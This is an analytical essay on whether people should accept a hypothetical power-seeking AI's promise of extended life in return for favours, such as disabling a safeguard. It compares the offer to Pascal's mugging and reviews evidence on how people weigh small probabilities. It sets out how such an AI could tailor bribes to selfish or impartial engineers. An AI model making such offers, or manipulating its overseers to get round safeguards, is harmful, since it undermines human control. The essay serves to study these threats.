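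In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky warns that people can make almost anything look improbable by listing everything that must go right and leaving out other ways it could happen. Kaufman's list does this by counting cryonics as a failure if nobody can run a person as a computer simulation, although future doctors might repair the original brain instead. Forgetting a risk makes success look more likely than it is. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay arrived at about 5% without considering that he might die in a way that ruined his brain.

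### The parts of an AI's offer

An AI's offer of survival can be divided into conditions in the same way. The helper gets the promised life only if the AI gains enough power, can extend life, keeps its promise, and makes that life worth having. The probability of each condition has to be estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones have been met.

Some prominent researchers think an AI could well gain power against people's wishes. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He also warned that "most people could die", though neither statement includes a number. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems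 a not unreasonable ...", but extinction would leave no helpers for an AI to reward.

These warnings are about AI in general. A helper needs to know the chance that this particular AI, or a successor that honours its promises, will gain power. That chance is lower if rival systems could gain power instead, and no published estimate of it appears to exist.

There is also no agreed estimate of the chance that a powerful AI could greatly extend life. In his paper on timing, Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. He calls this conservative because it ignores more radical methods, such as copying minds into computers and keeping backups.

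The survey of neuroscientists has some bearing on copying. McKenzie thinks the doubters mostly believed that a brain's structure would not be enough without recordings of its activity. That would be less of an obstacle for a living helper, because the AI could record the activity too. A reader of his essay raises a different doubt, that the copy would be another person with the same memories. No experiment could settle that, so a helper who shares the doubt should give little weight to an offer of copying.

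An endless life would depend on physics as well as medicine. Yudkowsky explains that, under current physics, a finite amount of matter can do only a finite amount of computation, and the universe is expanding too fast for anyone to collect infinite matter. He still gives real weight to the possibility that current physics is wrong, because many simple sets of physical laws would let a computation run for ever. He doesn't put a number on that possibility, and a reasonable estimate of the chance of living a thousand years is little guide to the chance of living for ever.

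Finally, the life has to be worth living. Yudkowsky considers it far-fetched that a cryonics patient would wake in a dystopia and not be allowed to die. That outcome is less far-fetched for someone whose survival depends entirely on an AI that gained power through secret favours. Nobody appears to have estimated this risk, or the chance that such an AI would keep its promises.

Any estimate of the overall chance is partly guesswork. Suppose a helper estimates a 20% chance that the AI gains power, a 50% chance that it can then extend life, a 40% chance that it gives the helper the treatment and a 75% chance that the resulting life is worth having. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of 3%. A more sceptical person who halves every figure gets about 0.2%. To match the mugger's odds, all four figures would have to be as low as 1 in 10,000.

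### Reasons to keep the promise and to break it

An AI that controlled much of the world's wealth could keep one helper alive with a tiny fraction of it. Even a slight concern for the helper, or for honesty, might then be enough to make it keep its promise. But an AI with neither concern would still have a reason to break the promise, because doing so would save even that small amount.

Concern for its reputation could give the AI a reason to keep its promise as long as it needed something from people or other AIs who knew how it had treated its helpers. A newly powerful AI might depend for years on people who ran factories and power stations, and they would be less willing to cooperate if it had cheated earlier helpers. Once it no longer needed anyone, this reason would disappear, and no court could enforce the promise.

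In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) considers how a superintelligence might act out of self-interest alone if it gave no weight to human welfare and wanted something people own, such as zinc. If a government can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI does better by trading. If the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move their production to a rival, so a patient AI takes only part of what they have.

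Even without rivals, a patient AI would leave people enough to go on producing. Suppose that taking everything brings it 100 units of zinc this year and 10 in each later year, because people lose the incentive to work, while a tax brings it 40 every year. Taking everything then brings it 60 more units than the tax this year, but 30 fewer in each later year. The AI should choose the tax if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

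The outlook is worse if the AI has only one opportunity to take from people, because it then seizes whatever they have already produced. Thompson argues that people can still protect themselves by producing only what they need to survive until the AI pays them in advance for more, since it cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined.

Doing a favour today in return for life extension later reverses this order. Thompson's model therefore supports demanding the reward first, but gives little reason to trust one that comes afterwards. The model does suggest that a patient AI might look after useful people, and Thompson thinks even an AI that enslaved humans could provide healthcare if this increased their output. But such an AI would have the same reason to treat a useful person who had refused the favour. It might also stop once machines could do the work more cheaply than people.

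A longer promise is also less likely to be kept, because the AI has to keep its word the whole time. A 1% risk in every century that it changes its mind, loses power or makes a fatal mistake would limit the helper's life about as much as a yearly 1-in-10,000 risk of a fatal accident. The helper would probably live another thousand years, but the chance of living another million would be less than 1 in 10⁴³. An offer of a thousand years can therefore be a reasonable bet even when the same AI's offer of a million years is a long shot.

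### How much difference helping makes

The p in the test for accepting an offer should be the amount by which helping raises the chance of a long and worthwhile life. This is less than the helper's 3%, because someone who refuses may live a very long time anyway. An AI that could cheaply extend one person's life could probably extend everyone's. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that it would treat someone who refused, compared with 40% for a helper, and the other three figures stay the same. The person who refuses then has a 2.5% chance of a long and worthwhile life, so helping adds only half a percentage point.

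The ease of delivering indefinite life is therefore a weaker reason to help than it first appears, because it also improves the prospects of people who refuse. Helping makes the most difference, the full 3 points, if the AI keeps its promises strictly and gives nothing to anyone else. It makes no difference if the AI is generous to everyone or breaks every promise.

Half a percentage point is not a tiny chance, and even a much smaller difference in probability need not be Pascalian. Yudkowsky observes that one more dollar can only slightly improve any large project's odds of success. In his view, donating that dollar resembles Pascal's wager only if the whole project is a long shot.

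Friedman gives an everyday example. Alcor's members receive a medallion listing whom medical staff should call. Before a 20-minute walk, he noticed that his was upstairs. He reasoned that if membership was worth its price, fetching the medallion was worth up to that price multiplied by the chance of dying on the walk. If membership cost $100,000 and the chance was one in a million, fetching the medallion would be worth up to 10 cents of effort. He went upstairs, though he wasn't sure he should have.

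The helper's half-point gain can easily turn into a loss, because helping the AI may make a fatal outcome more likely. Suppose the favour adds a 20% risk, not included in the earlier figures, that the AI kills everyone, including the helper. The helper's chance of a long life then falls from 3% to 2.4%, below the 2.5% for refusing. Any added risk above one in six makes helping worse than refusing.

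The risk that helpers should accept is even lower, because they would also lose the life they already have. For someone who has 40 years left and would live 10,000 years if all went well, an added risk of about 15% cancels the benefit of helping if every year counts equally. If the value of extra life is capped at 1,000 undiminished years, a risk of 7% is enough. These figures ignore the deaths of other people, which anyone with ordinary moral concerns would consider far worse. Giving the AI a few hours of computing time would rarely add that much risk, but disabling an important safeguard might.

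The comparison with cryonics fails here because Yudkowsky could set aside the worst outcomes of cryonics as too exotic to balance the good ones, while Christiano and Hinton are warning about the worst outcomes of an AI seeking power. The offer may avoid the wager's problem of tiny probabilities and still have its other problem, that the same act could bring an equally large loss.

### Survival arguments at ordinary odds

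Bostrom shows how strong an argument from survival can be when none of the probabilities is small. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, but building it carries a risk x of killing everyone at once. Building it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

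Bostrom also considers people who value each extra year less, using a curve from health economics on which doubling a person's remaining years makes them only about 1.67 times as valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40 and, on this curve, about 14 times as valuable. If we treat both lifespans as certain, this person should accept a risk of up to 93%. The curve with a ceiling of 1,000 undiminished years gives about 95%. In Bostrom's more detailed models of when to launch, diminishing value lowers the acceptable risk, but not dramatically.

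These limits are so high because the simple model offers no other way to live longer. Suppose people who turned down one risky superintelligence would still have an even chance of reaching 1,400 years through a safer one. Their life expectancy would be 720 years, and the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97% to about 49%. Bostrom's other models allow for waiting, and they favour long delays when the initial risk is very high and safety research is reducing it at a moderate pace. He draws no policy recommendation from any of them. The models concern a decision for everyone alive, but later alternatives also matter to someone considering a private offer.

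### Which defences still work

Discounting small probabilities does not justify refusing the offer if accepting would raise the helper's chance of indefinite life by around a percentage point. Even half a percentage point is 50 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. It also exceeds the higher threshold in *Rationality, Cryonics and Pascal's Wager*, where Roko ignores long-term outcomes for his own life with a chance below about 1 in 1,000. Discounting could still justify refusing to do a small favour that hardly changed the helper's prospects.

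If the value of a life has a ceiling, the AI cannot win by promising ever more years, but the ceiling does not justify turning down the original offer. With a ceiling of 1,000 years at full value, raising the chance of a very long life by half a percentage point is worth nearly five years. That easily outweighs a favour as bad as losing a hundred happy days, if there is no added danger.

Lowering one's credence as the promise grows has the same limitation. Suppose helping adds half a percentage point to the listener's chance of living another thousand years, and the listener's credence falls in proportion as the promise gets longer. The offer is then worth five expected years, whether the AI promises a thousand years or a million. The AI gains nothing by exaggerating, but five expected years is already enough to make the offer tempting.

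Hiller and Hasan's appeal to unseen benefactors is also no longer persuasive once the helper has some evidence about the AI. The helper then has to estimate the dangers of helping instead of assuming they exactly balance the benefits.

A policy of refusal is harder to justify on grounds of fraud alone. If an offer is worth nearly five years and the favour takes a hundred days, someone who accepted could also do the same favour for 16 frauds and still gain more time than they lost. The policy is much stronger when the favour is irreversible or could give the AI dangerous powers, because a single mistake might then outweigh the benefits of all the genuine offers. A moral constraint against betraying other people applies whatever the odds.

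## Are expected-value reasoners easier to exploit?

An offer worth nearly five extra years of life for a small favour would tempt many people who have never calculated an expected value. People suspect that expected-value reasoners are easy to exploit because of offers with far worse odds. Bostrom's Pascal loses his wallet because he calculates the expected value of the mugger's offer, while a passer-by who laughed at the mugger would keep theirs. If Pascal is typical of expected-value reasoners, a fraudster or an AI looking for a helper should seek them out.

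Whether he is typical depends on what expected-value reasoning commits a person to and on how people who believe in it behave. Theory can settle the first question, but the second needs evidence, and there is little of it.

### What the mugger needs from his victim

Exploiting someone means getting them to accept offers that you can foresee will leave them worse off. A person who takes a long shot from a genuine wizard and loses has only been unlucky, but Pascal's mugger exploits his victim because he knows the promised happy days will never come.

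*Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a potion that almost certainly kills the drinker at once but has a one-in-a-billion chance of giving them, their family and their friends a trillion happy years. That is 1,000 expected years for the drinker alone, so someone with 40 years left who maximizes expected years should drink it. A seller could charge this person a great deal for a bottle that the seller knew held only poison.

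The sale would fail if the customer capped the value of their life at, say, 1,000 undiminished years, because the potion would then be worth about 32 seconds, against 39 years for the life they already have. It would also fail if the customer's credence in the seller fell in proportion to the number of years promised, because a trillion years would then be no more tempting than a thousand. A customer who ignored chances below Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would dismiss the offer before considering the trillion years. It also helps the seller if the customer judges each offer alone and has no policy of refusing.

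Some people who don't choose by expected value would also buy the potion on a tiny chance that it works. A cautious person who follows Buchak's theory and sets no limit on the value of life would buy it if the seller promised enough years. So would anyone who ranks gambles consistently and always accepts slightly worse odds for a large enough prize.

Expected-value reasoning also protects people from many ordinary traps. Someone who values every dollar equally refuses most lottery tickets, because lotteries usually pay out less than they take in. If this person also caps the value of life, they satisfy all the standard axioms, and Kosonen's exploiter cannot get them to pay to have a choice removed. People are vulnerable when they combine expected-value reasoning with unbounded utility and a credulous estimate of p.

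### A selfish helper and an impartial one

Two people who both maximize expected value can still give an AI opposite answers. Suppose an AI asks an engineer to disable a safeguard. Helping would raise the engineer's chance of living 10,000 years by half a percentage point, an expected gain of about 50 years if every year counts equally. But it would also add some risk that the AI kills everyone.

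On the figures used earlier, an engineer with 40 years left who cares only about their own life should help if the added risk is below about 15%. An impartial engineer would also count the roughly 320 billion years that the other eight billion people have left between them, so a gain of 50 years justifies an added risk of only about 1 in 6 billion. The impartial engineer should therefore refuse almost any request that could plausibly endanger the world.

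The AI could respond by promising the engineer a life long enough to outweigh everyone else's, but this wouldn't work if there were a ceiling on the value of each life.

An AI would do better to promise long life to everybody. The possible gain and the possible loss then both grow about eight-billionfold, so an impartial engineer who counts only people now alive should accept the same 15% risk as the selfish one. Impartiality, though a strong defence against a bribe, gives little protection against an offer to save the world, and an AI that understood its listener would choose its promise accordingly.

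### Mugged by the future of humanity

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour describes a mugging designed for an impartial victim. The victim is a descendant of Bostrom's Pascal who maximizes expected utility, sets no upper limit on utility and counts everyone's happiness equally. A stranger in a pub warns him that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines and needs another £2 to keep the electricity on, so humanity will survive if Pascal buys him a pint.

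Pascal puts the chance that the plague is real at one in a billion. If it is real, he gives the story about the pint a one in a million chance, so the chance that the whole tale is true is one in a quadrillion. But he has accepted that the Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years, or about ten quadrillion lives, so the pint saves ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out before the billion years are up anyway, and the mugger agrees to divide by a hundred. That leaves a tenth of a life, and Pascal buys the pint. The mugger equates a tenth of a life with 200 days, but the correct figure is 2,000, since he assumes a life of 20,000 days.

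Some of the defences against Bostrom's mugger fail here. A ceiling on the value of a single life doesn't help, because every life at stake is of ordinary length. Monton's threshold for ignoring small chances is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, and Pascal gives the story twice that chance, so the threshold doesn't let him ignore it. The mugger's largest number, ten quadrillion, comes from published estimates of humanity's future that he hands to Pascal. Pascal checks them online, so he cannot dismiss the number as made up.

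The weak part of the story is the claim that £2 for a pint would save a vaccine laboratory. Pascal has only the stranger's word for it, and one in a million is a generous estimate of its probability. But even if the probability were a thousand times lower, the expected benefit would still be two days of someone's life, which is worth the price of a pint.

If the impartial engineer also counts future people, about 10¹⁸ years of life are at stake, so 50 extra years for the engineer would justify an added risk of only 1 in 20 quadrillion. This makes the engineer almost impossible to bribe with a longer life, but it also makes them respond to absurdly small chances of saving or destroying the world.

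Balfour's mugger then tells Pascal that he will be mugged "every waking moment", because every action slightly changes the risk of extinction. If Pascal drives to one shop, he passes a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that this shop's branding is a calming blue and its rival's is a fierce orange, so supporting the blue shop might one day stop an irritable politician from doing something rash. He hopes that such stories cancel out, but the mugger replies that they would have to cancel exactly. Hiller and Hasan's unseen benefactors raise the same difficulty.

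In this part of the dialogue, Pascal is paralysed rather than exploited, because nobody gains when he agonises over where to shop. Someone could exploit him by choosing which stories he hears. For example, the owner of the orange shop would only have to mention the envoy and leave out the colours.

### How people treat small chances

None of this shows that people who calculate are easier to fool in practice. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) provides some indirect evidence. Frederick gave 3,428 people, mostly American students, three puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10. A third of the participants got all three puzzles wrong, and 17% got all three right. Many also chose between a sure sum and a gamble, nearly always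 hypothetically.

| Choice | Average value of the gamble | Gambled, none right | Gambled, all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 or a 15% chance of $1,000,000 | $150,000 | 31% | 60% |
| $100 or a 3% chance of $7,000 | $210 | 8% | 21% |
| $60 or a 1% chance of $5,000 | $50 | 19% | 32% |
| $5 or a 1% chance of $80 | $0.80 | 27% | 37% |

High scorers gambled more than low scorers when the gamble had the higher average payoff, as people who reason by expected value would. But they also gambled more when it had the lower average payoff. Across five such gambles, 31% of high scorers took the risk, compared with 19% of low scorers. Someone who gives up a sure $5 for a gamble worth 80 cents on average is not following expected value in dollars. Frederick concludes that a habit of computing expected values cannot be the whole explanation.

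Most of the high scorers (79%) refused a 3% chance of $7,000, although its expected value was more than twice the sure $100, so these results don't show that clever people generally fall for long shots. Among men, 30% of high scorers took that gamble, compared with 6% of low scorers. Among women, 8% of both groups took it. Some of these groups had only a few dozen people, so the difference could be partly luck.

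The results for losses are closer to the mugger's threats. When asked to choose between losing $100 for certain and a 3% chance of losing $7,000, 72% of high scorers accepted the certain loss, compared with 37% of low scorers. The high scorers were right to pay at those odds, since the gamble would have cost them $210 on average. A mugger would be relying on the same habit at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, but the study didn't test any chance smaller than 1%.

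Researchers also disagree about what the puzzles measure. *Correlations of cognitive reflection with judgments and choices* (2010) reports that several studies linked high scores to the choices that expected utility theory predicts. Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that the puzzles require skill with numbers as well as a willingness to question one's first answer. The two could have opposite effects on someone who meets a mugger, because skill with numbers makes the multiplication easier, while reflection might prompt them to ask where the numbers came from.

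There is good evidence that people who do no calculations can give small chances too much weight. In an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 72 people chose between 5 Israeli pounds for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000. The options have the same expected value, but 72% preferred the gamble. When the same sums were losses, 83% preferred the certain loss of 5 pounds. A mugger could exploit the first preference by promising a prize and the second by threatening a disaster.

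In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted a formula to later experiments, and it implies that people treat a 1% chance of a gain as if it were about 5.5%. If the formula held for the smallest chances, people would exaggerate the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion chance by a factor of nearly two million, and an ordinary person would be easier to mug than someone who used the true odds. But this extrapolates very far from the experiments, and Kahneman and Tversky thought that people sometimes exaggerate extremely unlikely events and sometimes ignore them, which would make them safe from the mugger.

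Research on real fraud is mixed too. In 2006 the Consumer Fraud Research Group reported that American victims of investment fraud did better than non-victims on questions about finance, so financial knowledge evidently doesn't make people immune. But people who know about investments are more likely to invest, and therefore to meet investment fraudsters. These fraudsters also usually claim that a high return is likely or even guaranteed, so their victims have misjudged the probability p rather than knowingly accepted a tiny one.

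### Effective altruists and readers of LessWrong

The effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of doing the most good, is an obvious place to look for people who reason by expected value. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* reports survey answers from about 3,000 people involved in the movement in late 2022. Of these, 66% were comfortable supporting "low-probability, high-impact interventions" and 19% were not. Expected-value reasoning also requires risk neutrality, which means valuing a gamble at exactly its average outcome, and far fewer respondents accepted that. Only 37% endorsed being roughly risk-neutral even if it made them more likely to have no impact at all, and 41% disagreed.

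Risk neutrality was more popular among men and among people more involved in the movement. Two years later, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, by Pedersen and Moss, found from about 1,850 responses that the average answer neither favored nor opposed risk neutrality and that attitudes had hardly changed.

Even in this movement, people who call themselves risk-neutral are a minority. The question was also about charity, and someone may fund ten research projects that will probably fail, because other donors are funding hundreds more and a few will succeed, but still refuse to risk their only life on a long shot. The survey didn't define a "low" probability either. If a respondent had in mind a 5% chance of preventing a pandemic, their answer doesn't show what they would do at the mugger's odds.

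Surveys of LessWrong, the rationality forum that Yudkowsky founded, have asked about cryonics, which at least concerns the respondent's own survival. According to *LessWrong and cryonics*, a sixth of the forum's long-standing members had signed up for cryonics by 2012, and no newcomers had. Yet the long-standing members gave it a lower chance of working than the newcomers did. One reader suggested that spending time on the forum makes people more willing to act on strange ideas. If so, they might also be more willing to act on a strange offer. But cryonics enthusiasts may instead be more likely to stay on the forum for years, and these figures are consistent with both explanations.

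Brain Preservation Foundation's *Interest in cryonics from the Less Wrong 2016 survey* counted 47 people who had signed up for cryonics or were finishing the paperwork. That is about 50,000 times as many as the rate in the world's population would predict, but only about 2% of respondents. In the same survey, 252 of 1,766 people named the site's enthusiasm for cryonics as one of their main frustrations with the site. In the *ACX 2021 survey*, which asked readers of the related blog Astral Codex Ten about preserving people for later revival, 45% had not signed up and did not intend to, and another 17% were unsure or had never thought about it. People who choose to fill in a survey on this subject are probably more interested in it than other readers.

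Signing up for cryonics is poor evidence that someone is too easily swayed by tiny chances. Respondents to the 2012 LessWrong survey gave it an 18% chance of working on average, and buying a modest chance of survival at a price one can afford is consistent with most decision theories.

### Bankman-Fried's double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and once one of effective altruism's largest donors, is the best-known person to have publicly endorsed extreme gambles. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in January 2022 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*. Bankman-Fried confirmed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian and said he felt "very strongly" that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

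Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried agreed to keep playing on the assumption that the two Earths would not interact, since otherwise a second one might not double the value. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead him into nonexistence, as in the St. Petersburg paradox. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead instead to "an enormously valuable existence".

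| Rounds played | Earths if every round is won | Chance that anything is left | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 55 | 36 quadrillion | 1 in 12 quadrillion | 2.97 |

After 55 rounds the odds are slightly worse than the mugger's, and the expected number of Earths has not quite tripled. The game works like the devil's tickets, but each step is much less attractive because it only doubles the prize and nearly halves the odds. A player who puts a ceiling on value would stop early or never start, and so would most people who follow no theory.

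The interview shows that at least one rich and influential person was willing to defend this reasoning in public. It doesn't show how common his view was, and it is weak evidence that he was easy to exploit, because the offer of a second Earth was hypothetical. Before accepting the hypothetical he also asked, "How do you really know that's what's happening?", which Pascal should have asked the mugger. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, its customers found that their money was missing, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had presented him on its podcast as a positive example, withdrew the endorsement within days of the collapse. His case is a much better warning about trusting people who defend such gambles than evidence that those people are gullible.

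Bankman-Fried was also unmoved by the prospect of a longer life, which is what a survival offer promises. Cowen argued that a utilitarian should not spend heavily on extending lives, because persuading people to have more children creates happiness more cheaply. Bankman-Fried agreed and said he was "not very compelled by life extension research", though he thought it "really cool". On this view, an extra century of life for him is worth no more than one for anybody else. An AI that wanted his help would have done better to offer him a way to help billions of people, as Balfour's mugger does.

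Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, returned to the exchange two years later in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). The title's warning also applies to Pascal, because Bostrom's mugger had heard how Pascal makes decisions.

### Would they actually pay?

Holden Karnofsky suggested that many LessWrong readers found arguments like the mugger's persuasive when choosing charities. Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty sure" a large majority of them would refuse the mugger, and added that he himself would not take up a long-term project with odds as low as 1 in 2,000. Another participant proposed a quick test for anyone suspected of accepting Pascal's mugging: offer them 3^^^3 units of utility for everything in their bank account.

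This was an impression of a community he knew well and had an obvious interest in defending, but it fits the survey answers on risk neutrality. Yudkowsky himself wrote in *The Lifespan Dilemma*, "I love life without limit or upper bound". His utility is unbounded and he takes expected utility very seriously, which makes him exploitable in theory, but he would still refuse to hand over five dollars. He admitted that his reasons for refusing are not fully consistent.

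A participant in the same discussion suggested that this is because human instincts about risk develop through rewards of ordinary size. Someone who saved a thousand lives would feel proud, but would not feel billions of times the pleasure of eating a chocolate bar. Instincts trained this way cannot respond to a promise in proportion to its size, so the mugger's extra zeros have little effect on them, whatever the person's theory implies. An AI built to maximize expected utility would not necessarily have this limitation, which worried Yudkowsky in 2007.

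Some people accept the long shot when a survival offer is purely hypothetical. In one LessWrong exchange, a commenter described a choice between living 500 years for certain and a 1-in-100-billion chance of living forever, with death within ten seconds if the gamble failed. A second commenter would take the gamble if this were their only opportunity ever to determine their lifespan. In the real world, they added, it would probably be better to reject both options and spend a natural lifetime looking for another route to immortality. The first commenter would take the 500 years, thought anyone sensible would do the same, and pointed out that the second commenter's argument would still apply if the odds were hundreds of digits worse.

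The reckless answer here came with a condition much like Bankman-Fried's. Both arguments hold only if the odds are exactly as stated and there is nothing else to consider, which is never true when a stranger makes the offer.

Readers of an economics blog gave a wider range of answers when they chose the odds themselves. Ten years before writing about the coin flip for immortality, Caplan asked readers of Econlib (2008) for the lowest chance of living forever they would accept if the alternative was instant, painless death. He reasoned that if happiness stays fairly level over a lifetime, expected utility theory implied he should accept a very small chance, but he could not easily go below one in three. Even if he were completely selfish, he would not be enthusiastic at one in two.

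Caplan's readers gave answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One wanted at least a 95% chance of survival because he was in his early twenties and had plans. A 45-year-old wanted 40%, and another reader would have accepted 10%. A few said they would accept a very small chance, one of them because a painless death might spare her a slow one later. These were blog comments with nothing at stake, but readers who had just seen Caplan's expected-utility argument did not converge on a reckless answer, or on any single answer.

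An AI would have most reason to approach the people who build, run or guard it. Anyone who argues that these people are especially exploitable has to assume that many of them reason by expected value and also badly want to live much longer. The surveys of effective altruists and LessWrong readers do not establish either point, because they cover people who share an interest in certain ideas, not a particular job. There is also some reason to doubt that the two traits go together. Most of the effective altruists did not endorse risk neutrality, most of the LessWrong respondents had not signed up for cryonics, and Bankman-Fried took expected-value reasoning to an extreme but had little interest in living much longer.

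No one in these studies received a survival offer. Frederick's gambles were for money, with chances no lower than 1%, and the medical surveys on lifespan used chances of 2% or more and prizes of a few years or decades. A direct test could ask people how they usually make decisions, then vary the promised lifespan, the evidence that the promiser could deliver and the size of the favour. If expected-value reasoners are easier to exploit, their willingness to help should rise more than other people's as the promised life grows from a thousand years to a quadrillion, even when the evidence stays the same.
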